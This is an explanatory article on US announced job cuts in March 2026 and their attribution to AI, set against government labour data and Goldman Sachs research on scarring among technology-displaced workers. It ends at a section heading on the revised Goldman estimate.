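# US job cuts in March 2026 and the reception of Goldman Sachs's study of workers displaced by technology

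## The job-cut report and the Goldman Sachs study of April 2026

Two publications about lost jobs in the United States came out four days apart in April 2026, and news outlets soon treated them as parts of one story. The *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), which Challenger, Gray & Christmas published on Thursday 2 April, counted 60,620 job cuts that US employers had announced in March. Artificial intelligence (AI) was the reason employers gave most often. On Monday 6 April, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, two economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a research note on Americans who had lost jobs to technology over four decades. Its headline finding, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, was that these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the following ten years than those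 of people who had never been displaced.

The job-cut report counts cuts that employers planned in a single month, while the Goldman Sachs study compares workers' careers, large parts of which were over before generative AI existed. Neither finding follows from the other, though a reader who saw both in one article could easily conclude, wrongly, that 60,620 people had just begun a bad decade because of AI.

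### The two publishers

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which coaches people who are losing their jobs and helps them find new ones, usually at their former employer's expense. By the firm's own account, James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961, found little help for people in his position, and in 1966 founded the first outplacement firm in the US. Its customers are human resources departments. Its published record of announced job cuts goes back to 1989, and Andy Challenger, who explains the monthly figures to the press, is also its chief revenue officer. The firm plainly benefits from being named in stories about layoffs. That isn't evidence of miscounting, but its figures deserve the same scrutiny as any other private count.

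Reporters use Challenger's report partly because it comes out quickly. The firm set the release for 7:30 a.m. Eastern time on 2 April, and Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) is time-stamped the same minute. Sometimes reporters also have little else to report. In November 2025, when the federal government's monthly jobs report was missing, Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) used Challenger's figures and other private data instead.

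The report's detail is also attractive. CME Group's *US: Challenger Job-Cut Report*, a short guide for traders, points to the breakdown by industry and state, which the government's weekly count of new claims for unemployment benefit lacks. Most importantly, Challenger sorts cuts by the reason employers give, and it has listed AI separately since 2023. Journalists have few other sources for a monthly figure on job cuts attributed to AI.

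Goldman Sachs says it writes its research primarily for institutional investors, including pension funds, insurers and asset managers. Its economists cover 48 national economies, and the bank says its work for these clients includes forecasts, economic models and indicators that it builds itself. The clients want to know how AI will affect growth, unemployment and company profits, and a study of displaced workers helps them estimate this. Other readers mostly see such notes quoted by journalists. Lichtenberg, the business editor of *Fortune*, called the Goldman Sachs group "Wall Street's most-watched economics team", and that reputation partly explains the attention the study received. The subject explains more of it, because many people in April 2026 were asking what would happen to workers who lost their jobs to AI, and the note drew on 40 years of individual records.

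### What the words mean

An **announced job cut** is a reduction that an employer says it plans to make, and any layoffs come later. Suppose a company announces in March that it will cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. Challenger records 1,000 cuts for March. Then 300 people take early retirement, 200 leave for other jobs and are not replaced, and the company lays off the remaining 500 in September. Under the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*, only those 500 count as "layoffs and discharges", and they are counted in September. The retirements count as "other separations" and the 200 departures as "quits".

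Most of the technology total in the March report came from a workforce reduction at Dell that Challenger's staff found in the company's annual filing, so the jobs counted in March were not necessarily lost that month. Oracle had reportedly begun laying people off late in the month but had released no total. According to a note under the monthly totals, some reductions consist of workers who will take early retirement or other special offers to leave. CME Group tells traders to treat the count with caution because it does not separate cuts due soon from distant ones, or layoffs from natural turnover, and it leaves out jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period.

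So the count of announced cuts can overstate layoffs and also miss some. The official category is broad and includes dismissals for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs. In October 2025, Challenger counted over 153,000 announced cuts, the most for any October since 2003, but Marketplace found that state unemployment claims had not yet risen. A delay between announcements and claims may explain part of that gap. Either way, announcements in one month are poor evidence of unemployment in the same month.

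**Displacement** is narrower than job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. A call-centre agent who loses her job when the centre closes is displaced, but one who resigns for a better offer or is dismissed for theft is not. None of the three reasons is specific to technology, so if a company buys software and abolishes a post, the Bureau records only an abolished post.

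Mei and Rindels therefore had to infer technology's role from the worker's occupation. Their study defines a **technology-displaced worker** as someone displaced from an occupation that technology was shrinking, even if technology didn't cause that particular job loss. A typist whose firm went bankrupt for unrelated reasons could count. This is a reasonable choice for a study of what happens to workers after displacement, because she too would be looking for work in a disappearing trade.

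**Scarring** is economists' term for harm from job loss that continues after a worker finds a new job. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 a year loses her job and, after six months of searching, takes another at $54,000. The six months without pay are the immediate loss. If eight years later she still earns less than former colleagues who kept their jobs, the remaining gap is the scar. Futurism, a technology news site, objected that the term makes a social outcome sound like a natural one, when severance rules, work placement programmes or taxes on automation could change it. That is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it doesn't affect the measurement, because an estimate of scarring describes what happened to workers under the policies in place at the time.

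**Real earnings** are earnings adjusted for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings increased 0.3 percent* (2026) reports that average hourly pay rose 3.5% and consumer prices rose 3.3% in the year to March 2026, the month of the Challenger count. Real pay therefore rose 0.3% (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding). At that rate, a wage of $30 an hour would rise by about a dollar in cash but by only about nine cents in buying power. Real pay can also fall when cash pay rises. In the year to March 2022, pay rose 5.9% and prices rose 8.6%, so real pay fell 2.5%.

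The last distinction is between percent and **percentage points**. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation falling from 3% to 2%, which is a drop of one percentage point, or 33.3 percent. The Journalist's Resource, which advises reporters on using research, warns that many people make mistakes when comparing percentages, and Goldman's headline number is easy to misread in this way.

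In a hypothetical example, two workers each earn $50,000. Over ten years, the real earnings of the worker who was never displaced grow by 30%, to $65,000, while those of the worker displaced by technology grow by 20%, to $60,000. The displaced worker's growth is 10 percentage points lower, or a third lower in relative terms, and her final pay is about 8% lower. It would be wrong to describe either difference as "10% less pay" or "10% slower growth".

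### Three questions that the coverage joined

Much of the reporting in April 2026 conflated three questions that need different kinds of evidence: how many jobs employers were cutting, how many of those cuts AI caused, and what happens to people who lose their jobs this way.

The evidence on the number of jobs comes from counts. Challenger's tally is an early but incomplete count of the job cuts employers plan. The government's estimate of layoffs and discharges is closer to what most people mean by job cuts, which is workers actually losing their jobs. Payroll data add the total number of people in work, which can shrink without any layoffs if employers stop replacing those who leave.

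It is much harder to establish what caused the cuts, and counting stated reasons does not settle the question. An **AI-attributed cut** is an announced cut for which Challenger has recorded AI as the reason, so the label relies on the employer's own explanation. It can cover both a programmer whose tasks a model now does and a salesperson whose job was cut to help pay for computing. Andy Challenger said in the March report that companies were moving budgets toward AI investment "at the expense of jobs", and that AI could not yet completely replace jobs outside the technology industry. Outside economists had disagreed about the causes of the cuts well before April. In the Marketplace report of November 2025, Rucha Vankudre of TalentNeuron pointed to technology companies still cutting back after their pandemic hiring spree, while Pavlina Tcherneva of Bard College blamed a worsening economy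 for many of the layoffs.

To determine whether AI changed employment, a researcher has to estimate what employment would have been without it. One way is to compare **AI-exposed jobs**, those with many tasks that AI could do, with jobs that have few such tasks. The comparison depends on the assumption that employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the summer of 2025, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong took a similar approach in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* and found no significant correlation between exposure to AI and job growth, layoff rates or unemployment.

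On the same day as the scarring study, Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reported a separate Goldman estimate of AI's net effect on jobs over the previous year. Substitution, meaning AI doing tasks in a worker's place, had removed about 25,000 jobs a month, and gains elsewhere had offset some of that, leaving a net loss of about 16,000 a month. That is close to the 15,341 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in March, but neither figure confirms the other, because Goldman modelled the change in the number of jobs, averaged over a year, while Challenger added up one month's announced cuts.

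Challenger's staff record job cuts but don't follow the workers afterwards, so their counts can't show what happens to people who lose their jobs. That takes surveys that return to the same individuals for years. Mei and Rindels used records of more than 20,000 people to compare those who lost a job in a shrinking occupation with those who lost one elsewhere and those who lost none. Such evidence is useful for showing how long the damage lasted, but it can't show how many people lost work last month, or why. Applying it to AI also requires assuming that losing a job to AI is like losing one to the technologies of earlier decades. That was a plausible guess in April 2026, but hardly anyone could have tested it then, because the workers concerned had lost their jobs too recently.

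Many outlets also cited Goldman's estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers. That estimate doesn't answer any of the three questions, because Briggs and Dong were forecasting what might happen if companies adopted AI widely, not measuring displacement that had already happened.

### Timeline

- **13 August 2025:** Goldman Sachs publishes the 6–7% forecast.
- **18 March 2026:** Goldman Sachs restates the forecast, with a transition of about ten years.
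- **2 April 2026:** Challenger, Gray & Christmas releases its count for March.
- **6 April 2026:** Mei and Rindels publish their study of technology-displaced workers.
- **1 June 2026:** Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman now puts AI's monthly toll at about 11,000 jobs.
- **25 June 2026:** Goldman's displacement forecast rises to over 9%, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026).
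- **27 August 2026:** The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its survey of workers displaced from 2023 to 2025.
- **22 October 2026:** Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's updated forecast.
- **29 October 2026:** Mei publishes a follow-up on people who lost AI-exposed jobs, the subject of Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

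## What employers announced in March 2026

### How Challenger builds its count

Challenger's researchers look for planned job cuts in public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. CME Group describes the source more narrowly, as mass-layoff data from state labour departments. That data presumably comes from the notices that US law requires many employers to file before a large layoff. The notices are precise enough that Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, could report from them that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream would lay off 1,095 workers in Bakersfield, California, on 19 December. Challenger's staff clearly use other material too, such as Dell's annual filing and, in July 2026, a union's press release about 12 nurses in the Bronx.

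Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) notes that even plans that will take several years count in full at once. CME Group (2026), commenting on the April figures, warned that some cuts may only remove unfilled openings and that others may never happen. The count can also lag, because an annual filing mostly describes the year just ended. Some of the Dell jobs may therefore have gone months before March. Analysts quoted in The Spokesman-Review in autumn 2025 called the count a historically poor predictor of the labour market.

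Unlike the publishers of most economic data, Challenger doesn't adjust its figures for the season. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced an average of 207,756 job cuts in the first quarter and 176,025 in the third. Part of the difference comes from when employers set their budgets. School districts, for example, tend to settle theirs in February.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists each job cut under a single reason. The cuts listed under 17 reasons add up to exactly 60,620, so none is counted twice. But an employer with weak sales, a new software system and a large computing bill has three reasons to cut staff, and Challenger's staff have to pick one. The headings also overlap, since "restructuring" and "cost-cutting" could describe almost any layoff, including one that AI prompted.

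Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger's staff apply the AI label. Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its workforce in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a heading for cuts that an employer blames on new technology while only alluding to AI.

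### Up 25% or down 78%

Employers announced 60,620 job cuts in March 2026, 25% more than February's 48,307 but 78% fewer than the 275,240 of March 2025. The drop from 2025 mostly reflects one unusual event, the Trump administration's shrinking of the federal workforce. Government accounted for 216,915 of the cuts in March 2025 and 1,127 in March 2026.

Employers outside government announced 59,493 job cuts in March 2026, up 2% from 58,325 in March 2025. Their first-quarter total fell 1%, from 217,607 in 2025 to 215,092 in 2026. They were therefore announcing cuts at almost the same pace as a year earlier. This is probably the most useful comparison available, though headlines did not report either percentage.

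Employers, including government, announced 217,362 job cuts in the first quarter. This was 56% below the first quarter of 2025 and the lowest first-quarter total since 2022, but about 5% above the average since 1989. Cuts in March alone were 44% below the 108,435 announced in January.

A single company can greatly change the monthly total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for January recorded 30,000 cuts announced by UPS after it severed ties with Amazon, and 16,000 announced by Amazon. Together they made up over two-fifths of that month's total. February had no cuts on that scale, so its total was easy for March to exceed.

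Technology companies announced the most job cuts in March, with 18,720, or 31% of the total. Pharmaceuticals announced 5,356, education 5,258 and finance 5,114. Technology also accounted for 7,681 of the 12,313 additional cuts compared with February. Its first-quarter total of 52,050 was 40% higher than a year earlier and the highest for a first quarter since 2023, when it announced 102,391.

Transportation announced the second-most cuts of the quarter, 32,241, but UPS accounted for nearly all of them, and the sector announced only 539 in March. Health care was third with 23,520, its highest first-quarter total on record. Andy Challenger blamed the January health care cuts on inflation, labour costs and lower payments from the government's health insurance programmes, and did not mention AI.

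Employers also announced plans to hire 32,826 people in March, up 157% from February and 149% from March 2025. Just over a fifth of the planned hires were for summer jobs. Entertainment and leisure companies planned 8,071 hires and technology companies only 100. Hiring plans for the quarter came to 50,887, down 6% from a year earlier. Subtracting hiring plans from job cuts does not give the net loss of jobs, because most employers hire people without announcing it.

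### How much of the rise came from AI

The table compares the main reasons in March with those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for February.

| Reason recorded | February | March | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4,680 | 15,341 | 27,645 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 10,736 | 13,931 | 37,405 |
| Restructuring | 9,146 | 8,726 | 37,916 |
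| Market and economic conditions | 10,114 | 6,597 | 45,103 |
| Cost-cutting | 5,636 | 6,514 | 15,982 |
| Acquisition or merger | 3,342 | 3,693 | 7,534 |
| Loss of a contract | 632 | 401 | 31,817 |
| All other reasons | 4,021 | 5,417 | 13,960 |
| Total | 48,307 | 60,620 | 217,362 |

Employers cited AI for 25% of the job cuts they announced in March 2026, more than any other reason. For the first quarter, AI ranked fifth at 13%, behind market conditions, restructuring, closings and lost contracts.

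AI-attributed cuts rose by 10,661 between February and March, accounting for 87% of the total increase. Cuts for all other reasons combined rose about 4%, from 43,627 to 45,279, because cuts for some reasons fell nearly as much as cuts for others rose.

Dell may account for much of that 87%. Its cuts made up most of March's technology total, so they probably numbered more than 9,360. Only two headings in the March column, AI and closings, have totals that large, and a general workforce reduction doesn't sound like a closing. Unless the staff split Dell's cuts between several headings, they most likely filed them under AI. In that case, all other employers together accounted for fewer than 6,000 AI-attributed cuts in March, and closings would have easily led the list without Dell.

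Dell's cuts alone may have made AI the top reason for job cuts in March. This is an inference, since the March report does not list reasons by company, but it is consistent with January, when UPS's cuts alone were enough to put "loss of a contract" at the top.

### Whether AI took the work or the budget

Andy Challenger distinguished between roles replaced by AI and roles cut to fund AI spending, but most headlines left this out. He said actual replacement was visible at technology companies, where AI can take over coding functions.

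Meta's cuts in March look more like a budget decision. The company was laying off staff in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, as it shifted resources to AI, which does not necessarily mean that AI could do their jobs. The software company Autodesk had given a similar explanation a year earlier, when its chief executive told staff that the need to shift resources toward AI investment was one reason for cutting 1,350 jobs, about 9% of the workforce (Fortune, 2025). An expert quoted in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* thought that many AI-related layoffs were of this sort and had little to do with whether anyone could automate the workers' skills.

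The March report gives no reason for Dell's job cuts, so even if Challenger counted them under AI, a reader can't tell whether Dell replaced workers with AI or cut jobs to fund spending on it. Oracle gave no total, so Challenger's staff had no definite figure to add for the company, but they expected more technology cuts to follow.

The distinction matters a good deal to anyone using the count to judge what AI can do or to guess whether the jobs will return, though it may not matter much to workers on the day they lose their jobs. A company that has spent heavily on computing could rehire if the spending slows, but it has less reason to rehire for tasks that software now does well.

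Critics also suspect that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Companies have an obvious motive to do so, because "we are investing in AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". One of CFO Brew's experts called some of the announcements spin for investors. CBS News, in *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, mentioned the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a pivot to AI. Allbirds was changing its business, not announcing layoffs, but the rise suggests that investors value the AI label highly.

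Andy Challenger has given the critics some support, even though the AI figure brings his firm publicity. In January he said that the market appeared to be rewarding companies that mentioned AI. He also doubted that AI was the main cause of Amazon's 16,000 cuts, although Amazon's chief executive had said that AI would lead to job cuts in the coming years. He thought earlier overhiring and too many layers of management explained the cuts better.

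The Amazon case also makes the label slightly more credible. Challenger recorded 7,624 AI-attributed cuts in January, fewer than half of Amazon's total, so its staff cannot have attributed all the Amazon cuts to AI. They evidently don't apply the label whenever a chief executive has talked about the technology.

Changes in how companies explain job cuts are stronger evidence for the critics. In the first half of 2025, employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technology more broadly, according to CFO Dive. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some of those 20,000 were also due to AI. In October 2025 alone, employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, as CPA Practice Advisor reported in *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*. A few large announcements can explain part of the jump, but the rest probably reflects companies becoming less afraid of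 bad publicity, since AI did not become hundreds of times better at replacing workers over that summer.

Cuts listed as "possibly AI" fell from 20,219 in 2025 to none in the first half of 2026, so employers who would once have referred vaguely to new technology seem to have started naming AI. This change can't explain the whole increase in cuts attributed to AI. Even with the "possibly AI" cuts included, the total for 2025 was 75,055, while employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI in the first seven months of 2026 alone.

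Some of the remaining increase may be cuts that would earlier have been counted under vaguer headings. Market conditions, restructuring and cost-cutting together averaged about 39,000 cuts a month in 2025 and 26,000 a month from January to July 2026, a fall of 13,000. AI-attributed cuts rose over the same period from about 4,600 a month to 16,100, or by 11,500. Relabelling would produce changes of similar size, but so would an improvement in ordinary business conditions while AI eliminated more jobs. Challenger's figures can't separate these explanations.

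Some employers also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. Montefiore's leaders rejected the AI label, and an employer with a union contract or trouble recruiting may prefer to avoid the subject. Andy Challenger said in July that naming AI can please investors but drive away current and prospective employees, and he expected regulation to make companies more guarded. Critics are probably right that some companies exaggerate AI's part in their cuts, but nobody has shown how many do. Because other companies have reasons to hide AI's role, the true number of jobs lost to AI could be higher or lower than the number employers attribute to it.

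### The total since 2023

Two totals for AI-attributed job cuts since 2023 circulated in April. The correct one is 99,470, which Search Engine Journal gave in *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026). Challenger's PDF of the March report has 107,094.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 71,825 job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 to 2025, including 54,836 in 2025. Another 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026 bring the total to 99,470.

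The two totals differ by 7,624, the AI count for January 2026. The January report correctly added this count to the total for earlier years, reaching 79,449. In February someone apparently added the year-to-date figure of 12,304, which already included January, to that total, producing 91,753 instead of 84,129. The March PDF then added March's 15,341 to the inflated number.

Challenger seems to have noticed the error, because the web version of the March release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), has 99,470. That version mistakenly retains a paragraph of February's AI figures. Later totals also start from the right base. For instance, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 173,568 cuts since 2023 and 101,743 for the year to date, and the difference is again 71,825.

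The error made the long-run total about 8% too high but did not affect the figures for March. With the correct total, AI accounted for about 3.4% of the 2.9 million cuts that employers announced from January 2023 to March 2026. More than a quarter of those AI-attributed cuts came in the last three months of that period. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October 2023 Job Cuts Fall to Second-Lowest Point of the Year* (2023) listed 4,097 AI-attributed cuts for the first ten months of 2023, the category's first year.

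### AI-attributed cuts after March

The AI count went on rising for two months after the March report, then nearly vanished, and returned in November.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
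| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI figures for August to October come from subtracting running totals. Challenger's count for the year had reached 112,713 by the end of July and 120,136 by the end of September. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported 20,992 AI-attributed cuts in November and 142,393 for the year so far. That leaves 1,265 for October, in line with the roughly 1,200 that Goldman Sachs economists counted.

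AI-attributed job cuts peaked in May, when CME Group (2026) listed 38,579, more than twice as many as for economic conditions, the next most common reason. By then, the AI count for 2026 had passed the total for all of 2025. *AI emerges as most-cited reason for job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported the figure alongside warnings that employers might be using AI as a scapegoat.

AI remained the leading reason given for job cuts in June and July, but the totals were much smaller. July's 33,429 cuts were the fewest in a month for two years. Andy Challenger said that summer that AI was shifting the labour market without dismantling it, and that hiring plans for the year were up 25%. In October, Lightcast economist Elena Magrini said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the labour-market analytics firm was not seeing AI replace workers en masse.

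From March to July, the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI closely followed the number announced by technology companies. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts in May, when employers attributed 38,579 to AI, and 9,867 in July, when the AI figure was 10,970. In August the sector announced 6,103 cuts, its lowest monthly total of the year up to then (CME Group, 2026), and cuts attributed to AI also fell sharply. The AI figure fell by 97% between May and October, more likely because a few large technology companies had already made their announcements for the year than because AI was eliminating that many fewer jobs.

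In November, the connection between AI-attributed cuts and the technology industry no longer held. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own release for the month, put technology cuts at only 6,949. Even if all of them were due to AI, at least 14,000 AI-attributed cuts, two-thirds of the total, must have come from other industries. Andy Challenger likewise said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. Market and economic conditions were still the most cited reason that month, accounting for a third of all cuts.

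The spread to other industries could mean that AI was starting to replace work outside technology. Andy Challenger had described its effect there as limited in July. It could also mean that more companies had come to see AI as an acceptable explanation for cuts. The timing of the cuts is also uncertain. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their most in any month since at least 2012, and Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs until 2030.

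## What government and payroll data showed

### The official figures for March and their revisions

The government's first figures for March 2026 came out the day after Challenger's report. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), employers added a net 178,000 jobs in March and the unemployment rate was 4.3%. Figures on layoffs and hiring take a month longer because they come from a separate survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The first March figures from that survey appeared on 5 May in the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

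The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its payroll and turnover figures as more employers reply. It raised its estimate of the March job gain to 185,000 and then to 214,000, as Fox Business' *US economy added 172,000 jobs in May, beating expectations* (2026) reported. The revised March numbers for layoffs and hires come from the April edition of the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

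| March 2026 | First published | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Change in payroll jobs | +178,000 | +214,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | unchanged |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1,867,000 | 1,884,000 |
| Hires | 5,554,000 | 5,535,000 |
| New unemployment claims, week ending 28 March | 202,000 | 203,000 |

The job gain was partly a rebound. Employers had cut 133,000 jobs in February, and 35,000 of the jobs they added in March were in doctors' offices, where workers were returning from a strike. Payrolls grew by an average of 68,000 a month over the first three months of the year, but hardly grew over the 12 months to March. The unemployment rate fell slightly from February's 4.4%, but only because 396,000 people left the labour force. The number of people in work fell by 64,000, which is far too small a change for the household survey to detect reliably.

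Once a year the Bureau also checks its payroll estimates against the tax records that nearly all employers file. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published in August, reported 79,000 fewer jobs in March 2026 than the Bureau had estimated, an error of only 0.1%. The error was much larger in the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies. That industry had 87,000 more jobs than estimated, a difference of 3%. The monthly reports had shown it losing 51,000 jobs from January to March. The error built up over a whole year, so it doesn't cancel those losses, but it does make them unreliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The Bureau will make the final correction in February 2027.

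### One day's layoffs

US employers made 1,884,000 layoffs and discharges in March, according to the revised figures, or about 60,800 a day. Challenger counted 60,620 announced cuts for the whole month, equal to about one average day's layoffs and discharges, or 3.2% of the month's total. The 15,341 cuts attributed to AI equal 0.8%. These percentages indicate only scale, because many of the announced cuts would happen later or not at all.

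Most layoffs are too small for anyone to announce. Workplaces with fewer than 250 employees accounted for about three-quarters of private-sector layoffs and discharges in March, and those with 5,000 or more for only 2%. (Some of the smaller workplaces belong to large companies, since the Bureau classes each site separately.)

Announced cuts rose 25% from February to March, and layoffs and discharges rose 10%. Compared with March 2025, however, announced cuts were down 78%, while layoffs and discharges were up by 272,000, or about 17%. Federal job cuts explain much of this difference. They dominated Challenger's count in March 2025, but the Bureau found only 6,000 layoffs and discharges from federal jobs in April 2025. Federal employment did fall by 355,000 between October 2024 and March 2026, but most of the workers who left presumably resigned or retired, or left posts that nobody filled.

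The 10% increase from February to March 2026 may not reflect a real rise in layoffs. The Bureau described them as "little changed" because a survey of this size can show a change that large by chance. In April, layoffs fell to 1,692,000, slightly below February's level. The increase over the year is firmer evidence that employers were laying off somewhat more people than in the spring of 2025.

Professional and business services accounted for 133,000 of the 170,000 additional layoffs and discharges in March. The sector includes law firms and computer consultancies as well as cleaning contractors and temp agencies, so AI may or may not have contributed to the rise. In the information industry, layoffs rose only from 53,000 to 60,000, though they had been 39,000 in April 2025. Layoffs at the largest workplaces more than doubled, from 18,000 to 39,000, which fits the run of big corporate announcements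 early in the year, but this accounted for only 21,000 of the 170,000 increase.

### Few layoffs, but not much hiring either

New claims for unemployment benefits stayed low, at between 203,000 and 213,000 a week in the four weeks to 28 March, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). They averaged 208,000 a week, about 15,000 fewer than a year earlier. The number of people already receiving benefits fell to 1,794,000, the lowest since May 2024.

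Ott (2026) reported the latest claims in an Associated Press article, *Jobless claims fall 9,000 as overall layoffs remain low across the economy*, on the same day that Challenger released its March count. He also listed recent cuts at Oracle, Morgan Stanley, Block, UPS and Amazon. He described the labour market as "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that workers tend to keep their jobs but people without one struggle to find work. Employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs in 2025, compared with about 1.5 million in 2024. Ott blamed President Trump's changing tariffs, the federal job cuts and high interest rates, and didn't mention AI.

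March was an exception to the weak hiring, with employers hiring more people than in any month since February 2024, according to AP's *U.S. job openings were unchanged at 6.9 million in March* (2026). But they had hired only 4.9 million in February, and hires fell back to 5.1 million in April. Economists at Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, thought the small increases in hires, quits and layoffs might mean the market was starting to move again. They still saw the low-hire, low-fire pattern broadly continuing.

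The official data for March showed a modest rise in layoffs, which soon reversed, and a good month for hiring. Over the longer period, weak hiring was a bigger problem than layoffs. The number of people out of work for at least 27 weeks rose by 322,000 in a year to 1.8 million, a quarter of the unemployed. This is what one would expect when employers lay off few people but rarely hire new ones.

AI-attributed job cuts peaked in May, but unemployment did not climb later in the year. The rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October, and employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Employment Report*. AI could still have had an effect too small to show up in national totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for September raised the estimate of August's layoffs and discharges by 127,000, more than three times the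 highest monthly count of AI-attributed cuts.

### How Peng arrived at 16,000 jobs a month

To find an effect that small, economists compare occupations with each other. Elsie Peng, the Goldman Sachs economist who estimated that the US was losing about 16,000 jobs a month to AI, started with a score her colleagues had used before, which measures how far AI could displace workers in each occupation. Such scores are limited because they don't separate substitution from augmentation, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026). Customer service representatives and interior designers both have many tasks that AI could do, but an interior designer also has to visit sites and deal with unstructured problems.

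Peng therefore added a second measure, an index of complementarity built by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An occupation scores high on this index if AI can automate some of its tasks while the rest still require human judgement, creativity or social skill. Using both measures, she could sort exposed occupations into those where AI would mostly replace people and those where it would mostly help them. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors ranked highest for risk of replacement, while judges, construction managers and education workers ranked highest for potential to be helped by AI.

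The next step was a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much one quantity tends to change with another. In a simplified example with invented numbers, employment grows 1 percentage point less per year for each step up a scale of substitution risk. An occupation with 500,000 workers that sits two steps up the scale would then lose 10,000 jobs a year to substitution, or about 830 a month. It might still grow overall, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Adding up such estimates for all occupations gives a national total.

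Peng's totals were about 25,000 fewer jobs a month from substitution and about 9,000 more from augmentation, which leaves the net loss of 16,000. Augmentation lets an employer do the same work with fewer people, but it also makes the work cheaper, which can increase demand enough to add jobs. If AI lets three designers do the work of four, and lower prices then double the number of customers, the firm needs six designers. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it.

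Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. That is consistent with a loss of 16,000 jobs a month, which comes to 192,000 a year, or 0.11% of a labour force of 170 million. The unemployment rate would rise by about that much if everyone affected kept looking for work. If she was right, employers would have added roughly twice as many jobs in 2025 without AI.

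Peng's figure of 16,000 jobs a month is for slower payroll growth, which includes posts that companies left empty. Readers could easily take the headline on Lichtenberg's report, that AI "is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month", to mean 16,000 layoffs.

Peng thought her figure was probably too high because it didn't fully count the people hired to build data centres, or the extra demand for workers that arises when AI raises productivity and incomes. The figure could also be too high because telephone operators and bill collectors were losing work to older technologies long before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A regression will attribute some of those losses to AI unless it completely removes such trends.

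### Why the estimate fell to 11,000

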